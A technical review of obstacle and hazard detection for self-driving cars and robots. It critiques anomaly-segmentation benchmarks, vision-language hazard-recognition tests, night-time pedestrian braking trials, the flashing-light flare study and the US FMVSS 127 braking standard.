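Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so its score can't show that every class fits badly. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Blum and colleagues found that the method detected real obstacles very poorly, with an average precision of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for random scores. When set to find 95% of the obstacle pixels, it also flagged 44.8% of the normal ones.

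### Training on artificial outliers

Developers can instead include strange objects in the training images and penalize the network for being confident about them. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) took such examples from ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. Other researchers paste objects from COCO into street scenes. Training can reward high entropy on these objects' pixels, which means the network spreads its probabilities evenly across the classes. With three classes, the most even spread is one third each, which gives an anomaly score of 0.67.

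In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of detecting road obstacles. The highest-probability method had an average precision of 15.7%, while a network trained for high entropy reached 85.1%.

A network trained this way may learn to recognize unfamiliar textures rather than things that don't belong on a road. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that it can then miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in a lane. They cut objects from the surroundings in Cityscapes images and moved them onto the road, so that texture and lighting stayed consistent. After removing implausible results by hand, they had more than 6,000 images.

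Adding these images to their other training data raised average precision from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images. This fits their argument, but 6,000 additional images of another kind might have helped just as much. A test set of misplaced cones and bins would check the argument more directly.

### Scoring whole regions

Pixel-by-pixel scores often break an object into fragments. Many newer networks first propose masks, each covering a region of the image, and assign class probabilities to each mask. For every pixel and class, Mu and colleagues calculate

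class value = sum over all masks of (mask's probability for the class × degree to which the mask covers the pixel)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class value. Unlike softmax probabilities, the class values at one pixel don't have to add up to 1. If a pixel on a sofa has a value of 0.05 in a road mask, 0.1 in a car mask and 0 in every other mask, its score is at least 0.9. The network can therefore reject every known class at once, which gives *RbA* ("rejected by all") its name.

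A grey box can still go undetected. If the road mask has a road probability of 0.98 and covers the box to a degree of 0.97, the box's class value for road is 0.95 and its anomaly score is only 0.05.

Some systems send suspicious regions to a second, larger model that outlines the object, which takes time. Mu and colleagues list one such system at 0.28 seconds per image and their single network at 0.07 seconds, although the tests used different graphics cards. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 5.5 m while the two-model system processes an image and 1.5 m while the single network does.

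### LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Three projects supply most of the test images for this work.

| Test set | Labelled images | Obstacles | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 2,104 | 37 types of real object | 13 German street scenes in clear weather |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,030 | Pasted animals, furniture and other objects | Cityscapes, with artificial fog in some images |
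| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 375 | Real objects | Relabelled part of LostAndFound |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 26 types of real object, anywhere in the image | The web, from many countries |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 31 types of real object, all on the road | Germany and Switzerland, including snow and night |

For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues used a stereo camera on a moving car to film objects such as a pallet, a football and a toy car, and labelled every tenth frame. For each small patch, their detector tested whether a road-like surface or an upright one better fit the two camera images, without using object classes. It could detect an obstacle 5 cm high at 20 m, where the obstacle was about 6 pixels high.

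That detector covered only about 40% of the labelled obstacle area at an average of three false alarms per frame, and it missed a low piece of squared timber. Pinggera and colleagues treated some objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of the scoring, although a low object with a sharp edge can still damage a tyre.

The labels also affect how to interpret the results. LostAndFound counts children and bicycles as obstacles, even though Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. Mütze and colleagues, who tested Grounding DINO on the dataset, note that some objects in the test images have no label.

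For Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Blum and colleagues removed the children and bicycles and labelled the background as well as the road. For Fishyscapes Static, they pasted objects of random size into Cityscapes images, placing mammals mostly in the lower half and birds and aeroplanes mostly in the upper half. They kept most of the labels secret, so developers could not tune their methods to them.

A third part, Fishyscapes Web, used new objects from the web every three months. It exposed a weakness in one of Blum and colleagues' methods, which measured how unusual a pixel's internal features were compared with those in the training images. The method's average precision was 78.9% on the March 2019 version but 41.9% in June, after the researchers changed the objects and blended them in more carefully. Another method's score rose slightly, so the June version was not simply harder. The feature-based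 method had probably responded partly to traces left by pasting the objects into the images.

Chan and colleagues built the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark using only real images. The anomaly track contains animals, unusual vehicles and other things outside the Cityscapes classes. The obstacle track contains objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and only the road area counts toward the score. At least three people checked each labelled image. Developers submit their results to a server that holds the labels.

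### Pixel scores and object scores

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan both report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. The evaluator lowers the detection threshold until the software marks 95% of the obstacle pixels, then measures the share of normal pixels it also marks. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a rate of 1% means roughly 20,000 normal pixels wrongly marked if the whole image is evaluated. That is about 12 times the area of an average obstacle in the LostAndFound test images, which covers about 1,700 pixels.

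Even a false-positive rate below 1% can be high, because normal pixels far outnumber obstacle pixels. In the obstacle track, obstacles make up 0.12% of the image area and normal road 39%. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, the best in Chan and colleagues' 2021 tests, nearly three quarters of the pixels marked as obstacles would be normal road. At 0.07%, which some recent methods have reached, about a fifth would be.

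Pixel totals can also hide a failure to detect small obstacles. If an image contains one obstacle of 9,500 pixels and five of 100 pixels each, software that detects only the large one finds 95% of the obstacle pixels but only one of the six obstacles. Pinggera and colleagues noted this bias in 2016 and added a measure that gave each object equal weight.

For SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues count connected patches of pixels. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the area the model marks exceeds a set threshold, and a marked patch counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on an obstacle. Their overlap measure doesn't penalize a marked patch for covering two neighbouring obstacles. They combine misses and false alarms into an F1 score and average it over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

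The network with the 0.8% false-positive rate missed 177 of 388 obstacles at an overlap level of 0.5 and produced 158 false patches. At the looser level of 0.25, it missed 136. These counts use a stricter threshold than the 95% measure, which explains some of the misses. In other cases, the network may have responded to a small object but marked too wide an area around it, much as wire detectors do.

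The difference remains in newer methods. On the obstacle track, Mask2Anomaly has an average precision of 93.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. But *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives that method's object-level F1 score as 69.8%. Mu and colleagues report only pixel measures for LARAD, so their results don't show how many whole obstacles it misses.

### Results up to 2026

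The first two rows of the table come from Chan and colleagues, and the others from results that Mu and colleagues collected. AP is average precision, and FPR is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Both are in percent.

| Method | Anomaly track, AP | Anomaly track, FPR | Obstacle track, AP | Obstacle track, FPR | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (tested 2021) | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
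| High-entropy training (tested 2021) | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 44.3 |
| RbA (2022) | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 | 70.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 | 74.8 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 | – |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 | – |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 | 93.6 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 | 77.8 |

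The 2021 figures in the last column come from 100 public images and may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, but the progress is obvious. On the obstacle track, the false-positive rate has fallen from 16.6% with the simplest method to less than 0.1%. Because the labels are secret, it is unlikely that developers just fitted their methods to the answers. However, Chan and colleagues warn that repeated submissions could still favour methods that suit these images.

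No method is best on every set. PixOOD has by far the highest score on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, but on the anomaly track it wrongly marks more than half of the normal pixels as anomalous when set to find 95% of the anomalous ones. LARAD leads on the anomaly track but falls well behind PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. LARAD also wrongly marked a carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies, because nothing like them had appeared in training.

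LARAD has an average precision of 98.0% on Fishyscapes Static, 20 percentage points higher than on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The gap is wider for Mask2Anomaly, which scores 95.2% and 46.0%. The pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static are often larger, which makes them easier to find, but these networks may also have learned to detect signs of pasting because they were trained on pasted objects. A high score on Fishyscapes Static is therefore weak evidence that a network will find real obstacles, such as a pallet.

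Models trained on images and text can work without retraining. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines region masks with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method has an average precision of 92.8% on the anomaly track and 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The Fishyscapes result uses extra prompts, which someone has to write, for objects outside the known classes.

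### Dashcam videos of unexpected hazards

A still image can't show whether an animal is about to run into the road. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, blowing plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. Students supervised by researchers labelled the objects in every frame. More than 10,000 of the annotations mark hazards smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. The dataset has no training split.

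Software taking the test has three tasks. It has to work out when the driver started to react, choose which objects are hazardous, and name them. For the choice of hazards, the score is

score = hazards correctly chosen ÷ the larger of (hazards present, hazards chosen)

If a scene contains one hazard and the software chooses it along with four harmless objects, the score is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If there are two hazards and it chooses only one of them, the score is 50%. Naming is scored the same way, except that the description only has to contain the right class label. The overall score is the average of the scores on the three tasks.

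The software receives the video with boxes around the objects. COOOL therefore tests whether the software can pick out the hazard among objects that people have found, not whether it would have found the smoke or the kangaroo itself. The choice can also be fairly easy, because the scene most often contains three potential hazards when the driver reacts. If only one of them is a real hazard, a random guess would be right about a third of the time. AlShami and colleagues' simple baseline chooses the object nearest the centre of the image.

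The task of timing the driver's reaction is also limited because it treats human behaviour as the right answer, and a driver may react late or miss a hazard altogether. If software detected the danger two seconds before the driver reacted, it would be scored as wrong for every frame in between.

### Hanging obstacles, smoke and water

The obstacle track excludes everything outside the road area, and its labelling rule covers objects that the drivable area visually encloses. From a car, an overhead cable usually appears against the sky or a building, so detecting or missing it doesn't affect the score. A chain across a driveway may appear in front of the road surface, but it runs to posts on either side, so it doesn't clearly fit the rule either. The wire datasets used for drones include cables but don't test whether a network can find a cable it was never trained to recognize.

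The labels are also poorly suited to water. In the anomaly track, Chan and colleagues exclude background water from scoring. In the obstacle track, they label patches of road that look different from the rest as "not obstacle". This makes sense for repaired asphalt, but under the same rule, marking a flooded patch might count as a false alarm. Water depth is also hard to judge from a camera image, and a shallow puddle can look much like one deep enough to stop a car.

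Smoke has no clear edge, so annotators would disagree about which pixels belong to it. Overlap scores would then partly measure how closely a network matched one annotator's outline. A more useful test might measure whether the software detected the smoke and how long it took.

### Unfamiliar roads

Some methods do much worse on roads that look different from those in their training images. Chan and colleagues tested Blum and colleagues' feature-based method on two sets of road obstacles. Its average precision was 61.7% on part of LostAndFound but 0.8% on the obstacle track, which has more varied road surfaces. The network trained for high entropy scored 77.9% on the first and 85.1% on the second. Developers therefore have to test a method on other sets to find out whether a good result on one carries over.

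*Generalize or Detect?* (2024), which introduced MultiShiftSeg, tests models on unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions together, as they might occur on a real road. One of its test sets has 200 images in various weather conditions and at night, with inpainted objects, and another has 240 computer-generated images. Neither uses real obstacles. Chan and colleagues photographed real obstacles at night and in snowstorms, but left these 85 additional images out of their 2021 experiments because the conditions differed too much from the training data.

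The way researchers choose the threshold also makes the results look better than they would be on a new road. To calculate the false-positive rate at 95% detection, the evaluator uses the test labels to find the threshold that detects exactly 95% of obstacle pixels. A new road has no labels, so the developer has to choose a threshold in advance. That threshold will produce many more false alarms if wet asphalt raises all the scores, and the system will miss more obstacles if a new camera lowers them.

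Every image in the anomaly track also contains at least one anomaly, and Blum and colleagues removed images from Fishyscapes Lost & Found if they contained no objects. Like the wire trials, these results therefore don't show how many false alarms the software would raise in an hour of ordinary driving.

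## Tests of whether vision-language models recognise hazards

Anomaly segmentation is meant to find objects that don't belong on a road, but many hazards are ordinary objects in a dangerous arrangement, such as an extension cable running across a walkway instead of along a wall. A vision-language model may name the cable and the walkway correctly and still describe the room as safe. Five recent benchmarks test models on hazards in homes, laboratories and streets, mostly without the boxes around objects that COOOL supplies. Models often do badly, but the scores seldom show whether a model failed to detect an object or detected it but didn't recognise the danger. Some scores also don't distinguish a model that recognises hazards from one that reports them everywhere.

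### Three ways to ask about a room

In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models 1,707 questions about indoor scenes. For each of 500 images, a yes/no question asks whether the scene contains any hazard, and a multiple-choice question offers four assessments, only one of which fits the image. The other 707 questions ask the model to list the main hazards in generated videos and panoramas, along with their likely consequences. Hazards in the whole dataset include overloaded power strips and blocked exits.

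The first two score columns show the percentage of correct answers. The third shows GPT-4o's score out of 100 for the open answers, weighted 70% for accuracy, 20% for conciseness and 10% for coherence.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7 | 91.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 55.0 | 78.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 90.6 | 92.0 | 68.9 |
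| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.4 | 63.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training on TSHA | 90.8 | 96.0 | 71.5 |

A multiple-choice question suggests that the room contains a hazard and describes it in one of the options, so the model only has to compare four sentences with the image. With an open question, the model has to notice the hazard without these hints. Most models scored higher on multiple choice, but the open questions use different scenes and a different scale, so the gap doesn't measure how much the options helped.

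Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as any model on the open questions but scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on the yes/no questions. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Gemini may have reported hazards in rooms labelled safe. If only a third of the rooms were hazardous, a model that always answered "yes" would score about 33%. The scoring software may also have misread its answers. Separate scores for hazardous and hazard-free rooms would help distinguish these explanations.

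Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's multiple-choice score by 33 points and its open-question score by 10.4. But when people rated the open answers, the gain was only 2.4 points, from 70.9 to 73.3. The model may have learned less about recognizing hazards than about what correct options tend to look like and how to write answers that language models rate highly. The training and test sets may also overlap. Yu and colleagues write that they reserved the panoramas for testing, yet they list 307 in the training set and 307 in the test set. If these are the same images, the trained models had already seen many of the open questions.

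### Overlooked objects and failed reasoning

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a video generator and others from a physics simulator. The models received each video in two-second pieces and had to answer "safe" or give the time the danger began.

In one video, a robot drives into a chair and knocks it over. A Qwen3 model described the robot as stationary and answered "safe". In another, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave, where heating could make it burst or catch fire. GPT-5.1 named both the container and the microwave, noted how gently the robot moved, and also answered "safe". A higher frame rate might have helped with the chair but not with the container, because GPT-5.1 had already recognized the objects but failed to apply the fact that sealed containers are dangerous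 to heat.

Pu and colleagues distinguish two errors that lead a model to wrongly answer "safe". In a visual omission, the model's explanation doesn't mention the key object. In a reasoning deficit, the model names the objects but doesn't foresee the danger. For the mildest incidents, which would need no medical treatment or cause less than 100 yuan of damage, the visual omission figure was 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. The reasoning deficit figure was higher for the gravest incidents, reaching 17.2% for Qwen3. The researchers suggest that minor incidents offer few visual cues, while grave ones require more foresight.

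The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of. They are most likely percentages of all videos of the given severity, because some figures in the error analysis nearly match shares of all videos in the main results. Premature warnings are 53.2% in one and 53.9% in the other for InternVL3.5-8B, but 29.9% and 37.9% for GPT-5.1. If the percentages are instead shares of each model's errors, the 48.0% figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 overlooked the key object in nearly half of the mild incidents.

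The definitions also limit what the split between omissions and reasoning deficits can show. Pu and colleagues count omissions only where the hazard is visually obvious or depends on a simple property such as heat, and reasoning deficits only where the danger is hidden or still to come. If a model names a hot pan but calls it safe, the error fits neither category. Reasoning deficits may be more common in serious incidents simply because more of those videos contain hidden dangers.

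Results for HD-Guard, the researchers' own system, suggest that the two categories leave out many misses. HD-Guard uses a small, fast model to screen every frame and a larger one to examine doubtful cases. It flagged 86.5% of the videos and gave no warning in the other 59 or so. In the error analysis, however, it had visual omissions in only 0.5% of the more obvious cases and no reasoning deficits. Most of the 59 misses must therefore fall outside both categories, perhaps because the system named the object but judged it safe.

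A model's explanation also doesn't always include everything the model processed. It can leave out an object that the image encoder captured, as may happen when the instruction is narrow. Follow-up questions that test recognition and knowledge separately, like those of Vo and colleagues, would show more clearly which of the two failed.

### Replacing the image with a description

Describing the scene in text also separates the two failures, because the model no longer has to find the objects. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) did this with scene graphs, which list objects, their states and the relations between them. A scene graph for the cable might contain "cable, lies across, walkway".

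The researchers had GPT-5 turn written laboratory scenarios into scene graphs, then used an image generator to make images from the graphs. The dataset, LabHazVision, has 1,207 images of 362 scenarios, some hazardous and some safe. The researchers tested seven models with different combinations of image and text. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one of the weaker models.

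| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0 |
| Image, with an instruction to write a scene graph first | 0.22 |
| Correct scene graph, without properties such as "flammable" | 0.54 |
| Correct scene graph, with those properties | 0.72 |
| Image and correct scene graph together | 0.11 |

An F1 of 0 means the model never correctly flagged a hazardous scene from the image alone. With the correct graph, it flagged many. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that models have learned safety rules but have trouble extracting the relations between objects from pixels. This fits the scores, but it is harder to explain the last row this way, because the model still had the correct graph and adding the image lowered its F1 from 0.72 to 0.11. The model may default to "safe" whenever it receives an image, regardless of the text.

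A correct graph replaces vision and also identifies the relevant objects, because it contains only the key objects in the scenario. A real laboratory bench may hold dozens of irrelevant bottles, so a fairer comparison would use graphs that list the clutter too. The difficulty with images also varies between models. Another model in the study had an F1 of 0.68 from the image alone and 0.78 when it had to write its own scene graph first.

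Training can improve this intermediate step. Chakraborty and colleagues rewarded models for writing a scene graph before the answer and for directing attention to the relevant parts of the image. For Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, this training nearly doubled F1 on the generated images and roughly tripled it on a small set of real ones.

### Searching a simulated home

A real inspection also requires walking around and looking in the right places. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulator. It is unrelated to the similarly named HomeSafe-Bench, which uses robot videos. In each inspection, a model has at most 20 steps to walk, turn, look up or down, and report hazards. Each of the 1,000 inspections contains one to five hazards, such as a pillow on a stove or a bowl in a walkway. A report counts only if it gives the right type of hazard and the right objects.

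One person who inspected 50 of these homes reached an F1 of 98.0%. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, reached 34.7%, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision, reached 30.8%. Seed-2.0-Pro found 43.3% of the fire hazards and 39.8% of the trip hazards, while GPT-5.5 found only 9.0% of the fire hazards and 57.1% of the trip hazards. GPT-5.5 may have missed more fire hazards because recognizing one requires identifying both the pillow and the stove and connecting them, whereas an object in a walkway is a hazard almost by its position alone. That difference does not explain Seed-2.0-Pro's results.

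While building the benchmark, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a description of each of 3,042 candidate hazards and ten views of the spot. They kept only the 580 that it classified as both visible and dangerous, and drew the test hazards from those. When GPT-5.5 had to search without descriptions, it found 31.2% of the hazards in the test. It could therefore confirm a hazard when given a description and good views, but usually did not find one by itself.

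Yao and colleagues mainly blame poor recognition of risk, but their results suggest that poor exploration also matters. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little. If a hazard never entered its view, the model missed it because of poor search rather than poor vision.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on example inspections. The examples explained each step using only what was visible at that point, so the model would not learn to act as if it already knew where the hazard was. Its F1 rose from 18.7% to 45.3%, well above GPT-5.5's. But when the researchers disabled walking, the trained model scored 29.2% and GPT-5.5 28.4%. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore seems to come from moving to better viewpoints. The simulator could help test this by showing which of the missed hazards had been in view, because it can count how many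 pixels an object fills in each view. Yao and colleagues already used these counts to check their training examples.

### Roads in Bangladesh

A driver also has to judge how soon a hazard could cause harm and how serious it is. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 selected photographs of Bangladeshi roads, 445 with a major hazard and 55 without. Many show rickshaws, informal crossings, flooded streets or buses that block the view. The models had to decide whether there was a hazard, name its main type, judge its timing and severity, and recommend what the driver should do.

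The table compares the best model on three of these tasks with a program that gives the same answer for every photograph.

| Task | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a major hazard? | 89.2% | 89.0% ("yes") |
| What is the main type? | 38.2% | 41.0% ("rickshaw or easybike") |
| Is it immediate or latent? | 12.4% | 80.8% ("latent") |

The best model on the second task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, came close to always giving the same answer, choosing "rickshaw or easybike" for 426 of the 500 photographs. In some of these, the greater danger was a pedestrian or a damaged road, so a model can detect a rickshaw correctly and still direct a driver's attention to the wrong thing.

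"Latent" means the danger has yet to develop, as when a bus hides people who may be about to cross. The models tended to call such dangers immediate. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, because timing is hard to judge from a still image without knowing the car's speed. One student labelled each photograph and two reviewers checked the labels, so there is no measure of how often independent annotators would agree.

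InternVL3-8B had the highest accuracy for severity, at 61.2%, but it rated none of the 58 high-severity hazards as high, mostly answering "medium". MiniCPM-V-4.6 was less accurate overall, at 49.8%, but rated 22.4% of the high-severity hazards correctly. MiniCPM's result could be more useful to a driver, although the model also rated too many other hazards as high. All three models often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake, but did poorly at choosing more specific actions, such as not overtaking.

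### Hazard-free scenes

A model that reports a hazard in every scene never misses one, so a benchmark needs to include hazard-free scenes and report the false alarm rate on them separately to detect this behaviour.

| Benchmark | Test material | Hazard-free scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TSHA | 1,707 questions about indoor scenes | Some |
| HomeSafe-Bench | 438 videos of household robots | None |
| HomeSafeBench | 1,000 inspections of simulated homes | None |
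| BD-HazardVLM | 500 photographs of roads | 55 |
| LabHazVision | 1,207 generated images of laboratories | Some |

Overall accuracy can obscure false alarms even when a benchmark includes hazard-free scenes. An accuracy of 89.2% in BD-HazardVLM corresponds to 446 correct answers out of 500. A model could reach this by flagging all 445 hazardous scenes and recognising only one of the 55 safe scenes as safe. Averaging its accuracy on hazardous scenes with its accuracy on safe ones would give a score of only 51%.

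HomeSafe-Bench has no safe videos, so it can detect false alarms only as warnings that come too early, which were common. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 93.6% of the videos, but in 66.9% it gave the warning before the robot had started the dangerous movement. The best period for a warning is after the movement begins, while there is still time to intervene. InternVL3.5-8B had the largest share of warnings in that period, at only 22.2%.

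Some of these early warnings may be reasonable. In one video of a robot about to put frozen food into hot oil, InternVL3.5-8B issued its warning 1.6 seconds before the movement began. The stated reason was that the robot might drop the food. Pu and colleagues treat this as an imagined risk, but a cautious person might also have warned early. The annotators differed by 1.09 seconds on average about when a dangerous movement began.

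In HomeSafeBench, a model can raise a false alarm by reporting something other than the planted hazards. About seven in ten of GPT-5.5's reports matched no labelled hazard. This test is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the model would raise an alarm in a completely safe home.

A stronger test would pair each hazardous scene with a safe one that contains the same objects, such as a room with a cable across the walkway and the same room with the cable along the wall. A model that flagged every cable, or none, would get one of the two scenes wrong. To get both right, a model would have to recognise how the arrangement changes the danger.

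### Comparing regions

These benchmarks don't show whether models recognize hazards better in some countries than in others. BD-HazardVLM covers only Bangladesh, where the three models it tested scored 88.0% to 89.2% on road scenes. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, had similar scores on TSHA's yes/no questions (86.3% and 90.6%), but those questions are about rooms rather than traffic, and the proportion of hazardous scenes may also differ.

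Al Maruf and colleagues looked for signs that models expect Western roads. They marked 285 photographs in which a model might assume a feature that isn't there, such as a zebra crossing or lane markings, and asked the models to flag this risk. The models flagged it in fewer than 2% of these photographs. This shows that they rarely warned of the possible mistake, but it doesn't show that they made it. The prompt had also told them not to invent such features. To measure a regional difference, researchers would need to ask the same models the same questions about photographs from several countries, with similar hazards and a similar share of safe scenes in each.

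## Track tests, safety standards and the statistics of rare misses

Benchmarks test software on photographs or video, but a car also has to brake in time after it detects a hazard. Track tests measure this by driving whole vehicles at dummies and soft targets. Recent experiments suggest that clothing and lights meant to make people and vehicles conspicuous can make them harder for a machine to detect. But official tests cover few kinds of obstacle, and showing that a system rarely misses a hazard takes far more encounters than any test track can provide.

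### Reflective clothing

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect a person in its path and the driver doesn't react. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested these systems at night for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They drove three small 2023 SUVs (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road from either side.

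The researchers set the street lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US guidelines recommend 20 lux for crosswalks. They dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips 3 cm wide on its limbs and joints. Strips in these places help human drivers because people readily recognize how a walking person's joints move. The researchers tested each combination up to three times with low beams, and also tried high beams with the black clothing on an unlit road.

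The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2% (one of 53). The table shows the percentage of its speed each car lost before impact on low beams. Anything below 100% means a collision.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None at 0 lux, some at 10 and 20 lux | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
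| White | Some at 10 and 20 lux | 34% on average | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | None | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all runs but one |

Under street lights, the Honda slowed for a dummy in plain black but not for the same dummy with a reflective jacket or strips. The jacket improved the Mazda's braking on the unlit road but worsened it at 20 lux. The Subaru uses two cameras and no forward radar, so its near-perfect result shows that cameras can detect a pedestrian in this clothing.

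Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a whole person. Without the cars' internal records, they could not tell at which stage the software failed. The Honda and the Mazda also have radar, and reflective tape should hardly change a radar echo. Perhaps these cars brake for a pedestrian only if the camera software also recognizes one.

The study is small, and the researchers stopped testing a combination early if two runs gave similar results, so the 59% does not estimate crash risk on real roads. They also did not test road workers' clothing, which usually has strips on a bright fluorescent background that may preserve the outline of the body. The American motoring organization AAA did test the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. At night, the clothing sometimes helped cars avoid a collision and sometimes stopped them detecting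 the person at all, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. AAA also found that, overall, cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019.

In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), institute president David Harkey called it untenable that safety clothing might make people harder for crash prevention systems to recognize. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but Kidd and Spivey note that this benefit disappears on unlit roads at night, where reflective clothing matters most.

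### Flashing emergency lights

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a parked police car's flashing lights, which should make it easy to see on a dark road, interfere with detection. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles.

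Researchers fitted blue and red lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, switching on the lights halfway through. They ran four open-source detectors, all trained on COCO, on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors consistently detected a car with confidence scores above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell, dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD). In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

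Feldman and colleagues attribute the drops to flare, stray light that scatters inside the lens and changes the brightness of the car's image. Both the flare and the score fluctuate with the flashing. The effect also appeared in recordings from other driver-assistance cameras, mainly in the dark.

A confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard the car in the worst frames, and software that waits for several consecutive detections might take much longer to accept it. At 100 km/h, every half second of delay leaves 14 m less for braking. Feldman and colleagues report that adding object trackers did not solve the problem.

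The experiment doesn't establish what caused the Tesla crashes. The images came from a Tesla camera, but the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, and they acknowledge that their findings may not explain the crashes. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights, which supports the general concern but not this mechanism.

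Existing software for removing flare made the pictures look better but hardly helped the detectors, and it was too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues therefore built Caracetamol, which runs two detectors and combines their results. One processes the original frame, and the other, retrained on images of emergency vehicles, processes the frame after a neural network has removed the flare. With YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, Caracetamol raised the average score for cars by 0.20 and the lower bound of the scores by 0.33, while running at 30 to 50 frames per second. It should reduce misses caused by flare, but both detectors use the same camera, so neither can detect a car that the camera failed to record.

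### The US braking standard

The US government's tests for automatic emergency braking would not reliably reveal either problem. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will apply to new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines an automatic emergency braking system as one that detects an imminent collision with "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its performance requirements cover only pedestrians and vehicles ahead in the same lane.

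In the vehicle tests, a car approaches a target that is stationary, moving at 20 km/h or braking. It must avoid any contact at speeds of up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. Outside these tests, the system must brake for an imminent collision at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The pedestrian tests use adult and child dummies that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. Tests in the dark use low beams and high beams separately.

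Two more tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking, about a quarter of what a car can reach in an emergency stop. These tests cover only a small part of the problem. Truck drivers have complained of emergency braking triggered by overpass shadows or by guardrails on bends, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

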